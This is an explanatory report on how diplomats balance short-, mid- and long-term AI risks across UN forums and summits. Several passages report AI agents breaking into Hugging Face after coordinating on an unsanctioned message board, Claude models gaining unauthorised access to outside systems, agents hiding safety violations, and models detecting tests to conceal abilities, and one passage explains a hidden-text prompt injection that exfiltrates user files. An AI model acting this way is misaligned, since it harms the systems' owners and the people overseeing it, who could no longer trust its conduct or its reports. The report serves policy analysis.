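# Balancing short-term, mid-term and long-term AI risks in cyber diplomacy and international security

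## The three time horizons and the forums where states discuss them

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at AI summits, in United Nations talks on cybersecurity, at arms-control meetings and in the UN Security Council. The risks range from fraud and cyberattacks that criminals already carry out with AI to the possibility that people lose control of much more capable systems. Diplomats and researchers often sort these risks into three time horizons (short-term, mid-term and long-term) according to when they expect the harm to occur. States disagree about how much attention each horizon deserves.

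The disagreement matters because delegations have a limited number of diplomats and experts, and meetings have a limited number of hours. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) described two months of autumn 2026 in which states met on autonomous weapons in Geneva, on cluster munitions in Laos and on a wide range of arms issues in New York. A small foreign ministry may have to cover all of these meetings with the same few people, so preparing to raise an AI risk leaves them less time to prepare for other issues.

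Delegations face limits beyond staff and hours. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (2026), Ebner, Jamal and two fellow students at the Geneva Graduate Institute surveyed and interviewed experts on how diplomacy might reduce catastrophic AI risks. The experts named four main barriers to acting ahead of time: too little political priority, too little legal authority, too little technical knowledge, and misaligned interests. These are impressions rather than measurements of what delegations do, but a delegation meets two of the barriers, priority and knowledge, as soon as it has to choose what to raise.

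### Short-term, mid-term and long-term risk

In November 2023, Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats, proposed a scheme in *How can we deal with AI risks?* that pairs each of the three time horizons with a degree of knowledge.

Short-term risks, the "known knowns", are harms from AI that are already occurring or that people can expect from present systems. Kurbalija's examples are job losses, threats to data protection and intellectual property, loss of human agency, mass-produced fake text, video and sound, misuse of AI in education, and new cybersecurity threats. Governments are familiar with most of these and can often apply existing rules.

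Mid-term risks are the "known unknowns", whose size is unclear even though their direction is visible. Kurbalija's example is a few large companies controlling AI knowledge, much as they already hold people's data, and using that position to dictate terms in business and politics. Kurbalija thought this could happen in 5 to 10 years, and named competition law, data protection and intellectual property rules as tools against it.

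Long-term risks are the "unknown unknowns", among which Kurbalija included threats to humanity's survival, such as AI that turns "from servant to master". The term now usually refers to catastrophic or extinction-level risks from much more capable AI. One of these is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. For these risks, Kurbalija pointed to methods from climate policy, such as building scenarios and taking precautions before the evidence is complete. Kurbalija devised the scheme to argue that governments should address all three horizons.

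The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, counts 2 to 5 years as short-term and 5 to 10 years as medium-term on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Its medium term matches Kurbalija's, but its short term, read literally, begins two years from now, while Kurbalija's consists largely of harms that people already suffer. Carnegie also associates the later periods with "slower and subtler effects", while Kurbalija expects larger and more dramatic ones.

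Suppose an expert warns that people could lose control of an AI system in three years. Carnegie's definition, which counts years, makes this a short-term risk, while Kurbalija's makes it a long-term one because of its potential consequences and how little anyone knows about it. A delegation instructed to "concentrate on short-term risks" would therefore raise the warning under Carnegie's definition but not under Kurbalija's.

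The trouble lies mostly in the word "long-term", which mixes distance in time with severity and uncertainty. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, two researchers on AI ethics, took the label apart by comparing the definitions that other scholars had given. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found four dimensions in them:

- capabilities, meaning whether the concern is today's AI systems or much more advanced ones;
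- impacts, meaning whether the effects on society come soon or much later;
- certainty, meaning how well people understand the issue;
- extremity, meaning how large the harm would be.

The time horizon of an AI system's capabilities can differ from that of its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked, for instance, whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could make inequality permanent, in which case current systems would do their worst harm far in the future. They also found individual authors who switched between the two partway through, defining "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is.

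Severe risks can also be near-term. Ebner and colleagues defined catastrophic risks as severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harms, and considered those in the period from 2020 to 2030. Their respondents ranked the use of AI in warfare as the most severe risk overall, and armies already use AI in targeting.

The term "unknown unknowns" also does not fit long-term risks exactly. Erkeletyan explains in *Mitigating uncertainty* that, in the strict sense, the phrase covers unknowns that nobody suspects. Loss of control is a known unknown, whenever it might occur, because researchers have named it, debated it and tried to estimate its likelihood.

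Mixing the three time horizons has led people to argue about different questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Diplomats can repeat this exchange without noticing when one says a risk can wait because it is long-term and another answers that it is the most serious risk for the same reason.

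### Cyber diplomacy

Much of the diplomatic work on AI and security has developed alongside cyber diplomacy, an older field in which states negotiate over conduct and security in the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Radanliev (2024), in *Cyber diplomacy*, distinguishes it from cybersecurity, which is the technical work of protecting computers, networks and data, and from digital diplomacy, which is diplomats' use of social media and other online tools on any subject. A cyber diplomat may negotiate over who should be held responsible for an attack, or over confidence-building measures such as a hotline or a list of contact points, which help two governments reach each other before a misunderstanding turns into a conflict.

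States have pursued the UN strand of this work for more than 25 years, first through small groups of governmental experts and later through working groups open to every member. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, lists the results in a foreword to *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis, 2026). States have affirmed that international law applies to their use of ICTs, and they have agreed on voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible behaviour, on confidence-building measures and on principles for helping countries with less capacity.

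Who sits in a delegation affects what it can achieve. In the same handbook, James Lewis, one of its editors, recalls that some Western countries sent technical specialists as negotiators to the expert group of 2013. Russia sent a diplomat who had experience of the nuclear arms talks of the 1980s, and who at one point got Western specialists to disagree with their own governments' position. Lewis concludes that a diplomat with little technical knowledge is a better choice than a technologist with little diplomatic experience, and that the best choice, for a country that can afford it, is a diplomat supported by technical and legal experts. Many countries cannot afford this, so a subject as technical as the behaviour of advanced AI systems is expensive for them to take up at all.

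### How a risk gets onto an agenda

Agenda-setting is the process of deciding which problems get a forum's time, staff and text. Between governments, it depends largely on procedures, which differ from forum to forum.

A forum's mandate, which defines its work, limits the risks that delegates can discuss there. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, the task of the treaty's expert group was to formulate elements of an instrument on such weapons "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). The group had ten days of meetings a year (CCW, 2025). Delegates could discuss machines that select and engage targets, but AI-generated fraud and civilian models that escape their developers' control were outside the mandate, however serious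 a delegate's government considered them.

Even when an item falls within a forum's mandate, it needs a sponsor. In the Security Council, a single state can fill that role, because the presidency rotates among members each month and the member that holds it can convene a debate on a theme of its choice. Estonia used its presidency in June 2021 to hold the Council's first high-level open meeting on cybersecurity, as Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, recalls in the handbook by Salvi and colleagues. South Korea chose AI as the signature event of its presidency in September 2025, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The debate fitted under a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", so South Korea did not need a new one. South Korea also wrote the concept paper that framed the discussion, and a United Nations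 transcript shows the president drawing members' attention to it before the first speaker began. The same standing item covered the open debate of 24 November 2026, where Spoljaric spoke as head of the International Committee of the Red Cross (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

Lewis observes that the Geneva Conventions grew out of actual experience of war, and that powerful states give less weight to hypothetical concerns when they consider a binding agreement. If that is right, a state that wants to raise a harm nobody has yet suffered starts at a disadvantage, however large the harm would be.

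Chairs decide how a body spends its time. The CCW's annual meeting of 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by a disarmament group; delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. Another issue reported that the expert group's chair planned to open the March 2026 session directly with the draft text, again without a general debate, and urged delegations not to suggest new ideas. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later told the group that the chair would also draft its final report. These are ordinary ways to finish a text on time, but they leave little chance of adding a risk that isn't already in the draft.

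Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no state objects. The expert group applied this rule even to its working draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A single government can therefore delay even the agenda. Magnus Løvold, who reports on arms talks for the legal group Lex International and openly favours a treaty, describes an example in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, he writes, Russia blocked the agenda on the first of five days and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the group's next mandate. The conference president, quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), confirmed that some countries had objected to that word and that the 128 parties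 had settled on "elaborate".

States now have a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it does not specify whether the instrument will be binding. Lewis calls this type of wording constructive ambiguity, meaning phrases that every party can accept today and interpret later. Such wording keeps a subject on the agenda but leaves the purpose of the talks undecided.

A single objector cannot block a text in a body that votes. In the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that deals with disarmament and international security, any member state can propose a draft resolution, seek co-sponsors and win by a majority. But a powerful state can vote against the resolution and then ignore it.

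### The forums and their mandates

Seven bodies matter most for AI and international security. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, are held outside the UN, and the host government largely shapes the programme. Two UN bodies deal with AI in general, and the General Assembly confined both to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all governments, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The themes proposed on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site include AI's social and economic effects, gaps in capacity between countries, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on ICTs and international security, handles cybersecurity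 between states. It began work in 2026 and decides by consensus.

| Forum | What it may discuss | Do its results bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whatever the host proposes and the invited states accept | No; declarations are voluntary |
| Scientific Panel | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military field | No; it assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy |
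| Global Dialogue | International cooperation on AI governance, outside the military field | No |
| Global Mechanism | Threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building in states' use of ICTs; AI where it affects these | No; agreed reports are political commitments |
| First Committee | Disarmament and international security, including military AI | No; resolutions are recommendations, though they can start treaty talks |
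| CCW talks | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | Undecided; a protocol would bind the states that join it |
| Security Council | Any threat to international peace and security | Its decisions bind all UN members; debates and statements do not |

None of these mandates mentions a time horizon. States have divided the work by subject, with separate forums for civilian AI, ICT security and weapons, and a risk from any horizon can fall under several forums or none. Kurbalija classes job losses as a short-term risk, but they belong in the Global Dialogue and hardly at all in an arms-control meeting.

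The division between civilian and military matters is the hardest to maintain. *AI risks for international peace and security*, a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, says that people can repurpose civilian AI for harmful ends relatively easily, and calls the apparent separation between civilian risks and security risks an illusion. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is the clearest example. The safety of such a model is a subject for the Global Dialogue. A state's use of the model to break into another state's networks is a subject for the Global Mechanism, and an army's use of it in a weapon that selects its own targets is one for the CCW. A delegation worried about the model has to work out which concerns to raise in which forum, and whether it has the staff to attend.

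## The case for putting present harms first

If a delegation can prepare only one or two AI issues for a meeting, the obvious place to begin is the harm AI is already doing. People who argue for this priority rarely deny that something worse could happen later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. They object to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, and to superintelligence, which would exceed human abilities in most domains. They argue that highly capable models already exist and that governing them is urgent.

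Four arguments support putting present harms first, and a government can accept any one of them without the others. The first is that present harms have victims whom the law can already help. The second is that superintelligence is too vague a subject for rules. The third is that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI. The fourth is that, for many developing countries, the main harm is exclusion from AI.

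### Victims and legal remedies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described several present harms in its July preliminary report. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual deepfakes are increasingly common online, and they disproportionately harm women and children. Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning they reinforce a user's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. The Panel reports a link between this behaviour and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. About one chatbot conversation in four reportedly concerns health or wellness. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so if chatbots harmed even one in a million of them, there would be more than a thousand victims.

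AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal, have also attacked computer networks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

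Investigators can often work out who suffered these harms and who built or used the system. A legislature can then give someone a duty, and a court can decide whether they met it. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleging that the company could have foreseen it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

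Governments already have some rules to build on. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, a Council of Europe convention, and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. The paper criticises the Panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of largely untested frameworks instead of building on instruments already in operation.

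Close study of present systems also produces findings that companies and regulators can act on. Loi and colleagues report that AlgorithmWatch examined how language models handled regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the models' safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise regional candidates. The companies that make these models can correct this fault, and regulators can check whether they have.

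The main difficulty with putting present harms first is that rules for present systems may not cover what later systems can do. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident concerns the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices, which ordinary rules can require. But the Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

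Another limit of lawsuits is that they come after the damage. That is acceptable when a court can order compensation, but much less so when the damage is irreversible. Policymakers who wait for a clear victim may also face the evidence dilemma, in which proof arrives too late to be useful.

### Misuse of today's AI as a threat to peace

Arms-control specialists make a version of this argument about security. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, complained that high-profile warnings about AI focused on hypothetical competition with AGI, although people could already misuse civilian AI in ways that endanger international peace. Ovink wrote that the work needed to prevent this misuse is "already within our power".

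Ovink's main example comes from drug research. Chemists use machine-learning models to predict which possible medicines would be toxic, so that they can discard them. In 2022, researchers reported that they had adapted such a model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 in six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver a substance to use it as a weapon, but the case shows how small a change can turn a peaceful tool into a dangerous one. Biologists and chemists have long discussed such misuse with arms-control experts, but Ovink found no comparable contact between those experts and AI developers.

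Ovink later joined two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to study the subject, drawing on the views of more than 200 experts. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes a case from the 2023 Slovak parliamentary election. Shortly before the vote, when parties are supposed to stay silent about the election in the media, someone released an AI-generated recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate quickly denied that it was real but lost to a rival friendly to Russia. Researchers still debate whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped to make it. The harm was real and recent, but a diplomat who wanted to raise it would have struggled to say which state was responsible.

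Such cases also lack an obvious forum. Boulanin and colleagues note that the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, largely excluded the use of civilian AI as a weapon because military matters were outside their scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and a separate series of summits on military AI dealt only with AI that armies develop, so they did not cover hostile uses of civilian AI either.

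Some of the weaknesses that attackers exploit are well understood. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) records a session of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 at which Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal explained one of them, prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction on a web page, for example in white text on a white background. When a user asks an AI agent to summarise the page, the agent treats the hidden instruction as part of the user's request and sends the user's files to the attacker. Tiwari proposed requiring agents to ask permission before opening sensitive data, as phone apps do.

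But a familiar problem can still be hard to solve. At the same session, Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, said that states had spent more than a decade negotiating cyber norms in New York while the number of attacks rose every year. Tiwari doubted that policy could prevent most of the risks and put more trust in commercial incentives. Ovink also acknowledged that governments can hardly control the transfer of algorithms, that companies guard their code, and that people able to repurpose AI live all over the world.

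Events have also weakened one part of the security argument. Ovink listed "rogue AI" acting on its own among the worries that distracted the press from real dangers, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. Boulanin and colleagues do not ask governments to choose between the two kinds of danger. They found that experts disagree about which risks are most urgent, but that developers can reduce all of them in the same basic way, by looking for possible misuse and side effects of their work before they release it.

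### Whether superintelligence is too vague to govern

A legal duty has to specify who must do what, and how to tell if they have failed. "Prevent superintelligence from harming humanity" specifies none of this. Loi and colleagues attribute this problem to three habits of thought, which they associate with longtermism and effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation.

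Those who would put present harms first criticize what they call technological determinism. Executives and some philosophers assume that AGI is coming, and every other policy choice then has to fit around that assumption. Citizens are left to ask only how to make superintelligence safe, rather than which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

Longtermists also tend towards false precision. They often compare risks by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a policy that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. By this calculation, no measure that helps only the present generation can compete, however badly people need it. Yet the one percentage point comes from experts'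 personal judgement about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency.

Loi and colleagues dispute the habit of treating this calculation as neutral because everyone opposes extinction. They argue that it favours whatever is easy to count. Dignity, autonomy and justice are hard to express as numbers, and many people hold that a government may not violate basic rights whatever the expected benefits. The calculation also favours simple causes over indirect ones. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they say the bias they suspect needs empirical research.

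These objections are strong against one justification for concern about catastrophe, but a government can be concerned for other reasons. An event that killed a large part of the people now alive would be terrible even without counting the trillions of people who might live in the future, and ministries prepare for wars and pandemics whose probabilities they can't measure either. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and reject only the mathematics often used with that idea.

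Some long-term risks are less vague than superintelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts the inability to stop an autonomous system as one form of loss of control, and an inspector can test for that by ordering a system to stop. The Panel also points to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation and medicine already use. A government can write each of these into a rule that identifies the developer and its duties. Vagueness is therefore a stronger objection to resolutions about superintelligence than to duties for companies that train and run AI agents.

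### Who gains from talk of extinction

Some critics suspect that companies encourage fear of extinction because it suits them. Loi and colleagues write that longtermists "conveniently" concentrate on dangers that leave today's business models and investors' profits untouched. They reason that if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it does not, everyone may be dead and profits no longer matter. Either way, the warning costs a company nothing now, whereas liability for deepfakes or for a chatbot's advice would cost it money. Meanwhile, the company can pay for safety research and appear responsible.

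The warnings may also make the companies indispensable to governments. If the most advanced models pose the greatest danger, governments need advice from people who understand them, most of whom work for the companies that build them. Those companies then help decide what counts as a risk. Ovink similarly complained in the ORF essay that industry's definitions disproportionately frame the discussion, even among arms-control experts.

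In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) connects such claims to investors' money. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and a major part of its pitch depended on the claim that the AI industry was close to creating AGI or superintelligence. The company was worth more than $2 trillion when Maréchal wrote. Maréchal calls this typical Silicon Valley "speculative hype" and objects that people now treat many of the conclusions behind it as settled fact.

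That example shows how a company can profit from promising superintelligence, but not that it profits from warning about extinction. Such warnings might well frighten investors and invite regulation. The March 2023 open letter that Ovink criticised asked for a pause on "giant AI experiments", and a pause would have cost the leading firms a great deal of money.

Firms have access to UN bodies. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that the UN and its telecommunication agency were convening an AI for Good Global Commission, to be chaired by Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Its members would include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. But the commission's name refers to the benefits of AI, so executives can evidently get a seat without predicting human extinction.

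The industry is also divided about these warnings. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, allies of the accelerationists, who want faster AI development, tried to show journalists that effective altruists aligned with Anthropic were influencing government staff in Washington. This suggests that talk of catastrophe does not serve every AI firm equally well.

A warning can be true even if it serves a company's interests. A firm that sells fire alarms gains from people's fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The firm's interest is a good reason to seek evidence from someone else. For governments, the obvious source is the Scientific Panel, so a dispute over the Panel's funding is a practical test of this argument.

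### The dispute over the Scientific Panel's funding

The General Assembly created the Panel without giving it new money. Its resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to arrange support "within existing resources". At a press conference, a journalist pointed out that there were none, and Guterres said he expected to find funding, according to a UN transcript. The Panel's donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector.

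In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues noted that the Panel's report named these donors but not the amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of the members' own interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They also thought the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and treated the harms of existing systems thinly, which matched the research of some of its most prominent members. The central warning of the Panel's *Preliminary Report* is indeed that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) found one sensible point in the report, that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions", which people make.

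The accusation became sharper on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the Panel had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

The UN had already answered such doubts in general terms in its *FAQ* on the Panel. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. But the FAQ contains no promise to publish members' disclosures, which Tucker and colleagues want the public to see. They cite the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests.

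Part of the weakness dates from the Panel's creation. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and left its rules of procedure undefined, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* describes a stricter civil society proposal that would have barred industry-backed members and prevented donors from shaping the agenda.

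If donors had influenced the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to suit AI companies, its findings would probably favor them. But four days before Ahmed's article, the Panel published its findings on the Hugging Face incident, which embarrassed OpenAI. A critic could reply that any account of dangerously capable agents still advertises the companies' products. But if both praise and blame count as proof of corporate influence, no finding could count against the suspicion. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network. The dispute gives governments good reason to demand fuller disclosure from the Panel, but it doesn't change the evidence about AI agents.

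### Exclusion as a present harm

Many developing countries have a different complaint, which is that they do not build frontier AI, have little say over those who do, and often cannot use it in their own languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. Most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. Tucker and colleagues note that developers have optimised current models for very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Engtoft, the Danish ambassador, told the New Delhi session that about 20 people in seven companies held significant influence over AI's development worldwide.

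Guterres has taken up the same cause, saying that neither "a handful of countries" nor a few billionaires should decide what becomes of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, Iran said the voice of developing countries "must be heard", and China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. China is not an excluded country itself, since Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Its support helps put capacity-building on agendas but also gives China a way to win allies.

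In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that compelled Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and Tucker and colleagues observe that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion. A hospital or ministry abroad that depended on either model would have lost it through a decision its own government had no part in.

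Buying more computers can give a country more capacity without giving it much more control. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* explains that a country can have its own firms build data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI's models.

This complaint fits badly into a scheme of three time horizons. In 2023 Kurbalija placed the danger of a few companies dictating terms 5 to 10 years ahead, but many governments already face it. The complaint also competes less directly with concern about catastrophic risk than the other arguments do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, and a country that cannot inspect a model cannot judge its own exposure. Training the country's experts to test frontier models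 would help with both problems.

Governments disagree about who should have access to powerful models. A government that has been left out wants them to be cheaper and more widely available, while one that fears catastrophe may want fewer people to have them. Boulanin and colleagues note that the open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete over military AI. Delegations that disagree about open models may therefore be disagreeing about whether exclusion or catastrophe is the worse harm, even if they all want to deal with present harms first.

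## The case for acting early on catastrophic risk, and how soon it may come

People who want states to act early on catastrophic risk argue that, for some dangers from AI, a remedy after the damage would come too late. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the harms that AI could cause are irreversible, so states could not put them right afterwards.
2. Clear evidence of such a harm may arrive only shortly before the harm itself, or at the same time.
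3. States usually need years to reach an agreement.
4. States should therefore begin work before they are certain that the harm will occur.

A government that accepted this argument could still spend most of its time on present harms, but it could not wait for complete evidence before acting on catastrophic risk. How soon it would have to begin depends on how long an agreement takes and when AI systems could become capable of catastrophic harm. Past negotiations suggest how long talks might take, but forecasts of when AI will reach such capabilities differ by more than a decade.

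### Irreversible harm and late evidence

The most extreme irreversible harms are human extinction and people permanently losing power over their own future. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that loss of control over AI could cause a global catastrophe within 1 to 10 years. 80,000 Hours has considered this the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

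Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a more ordinary irreversible step. Once a company does this, anyone can copy the weights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that the company can then neither monitor how people use the model nor intervene if they misuse it. If the model later turns out to help people make weapons, the company cannot recall the copies, even under a court order.

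The Panel's July report attributed the evidence dilemma, the risk that proof comes too late, to AI development outpacing research. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the Panel, describes the same dilemma. At a February session on that review, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty and named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk. The Hugging Face breach became public five months later.

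Evidence comes late partly because AI is hard to test. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which could let them hide a dangerous ability. Tests also go out of date quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

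Even an AI company can miss what its own model does during a test. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that in August staff found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic therefore took about seven months to learn what its own model had done, and governments could not have learned of it sooner.

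Sometimes the evidence exists but governments cannot see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research and development (R&D). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Full publication would still not have settled how large the speed-up was, because much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

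The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and pointed to tests in more realistic settings, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release. These would provide some evidence earlier, but they would help less with sudden changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of the company's own assessment that a model's capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

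Someone could invoke the evidence dilemma to argue for early action on any frightening scenario, including one for which no evidence will ever appear. The argument is persuasive only where partial evidence already exists, such as when researchers have observed a dangerous mechanism on a small scale.

### How long an agreement takes

To have rules ready when a dangerous capability arrives, states must start talks at least as many years ahead as they need to reach agreement. If the capability arrives in 2040 and agreement takes 12 years, talks must start by 2028.

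Past negotiations provide estimates of L. States began to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and by November 2026 they had only a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, so L is more than 12 years in that case. For cyber norms, L was 17 years. Russia first brought the security of ICTs to the General Assembly in 1998, and governmental experts agreed on a list of voluntary norms in 2015.

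The UN can produce a scientific report much faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. But states did not have to agree on the report's content, because it contains evidence and no obligations.

The table applies the formula to three illustrative arrival dates. None of them is a prediction.

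| If the capability arrives in | and L is 1 year (roughly what the Panel needed for a first report) | and L is 5 years (an invented value for a fast agreement) | and L is 12 years (the autonomous-weapons talks so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | start by 2027 | start by 2023 | start by 2016 |
| 2030 | start by 2029 | start by 2025 | start by 2018 |
| 2040 | start by 2039 | start by 2035 | start by 2028 |

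At the pace of the autonomous-weapons talks, states would have to begin work in 2028 on a capability that arrives in 2040. For a capability that arrives by 2030, any measure that takes five years or more would already be too late. People often use this calculation to argue for opening treaty talks at once. If they expect the danger within four years, the calculation supports them only if the talks go far faster than those on cyber norms or autonomous weapons did. Otherwise it better supports smaller steps that states can finish in a year or two.

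T is also uncertain, although the formula treats it as a known date. A government that plans for the median forecast, the date by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance the capability will have arrived, has an even chance of being late. If it can accept only a 10% chance of being late, it should plan for the date by which forecasters see a 10% chance of arrival, which may be many years earlier.

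L is also uncertain, and more time for negotiation does not necessarily produce an agreement. The autonomous-weapons talks have lasted so long partly because some governments do not want binding rules. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was not due to a shortage of meetings. If L mostly reflects governments' unwillingness to agree, starting five years earlier may only prolong the disagreement.

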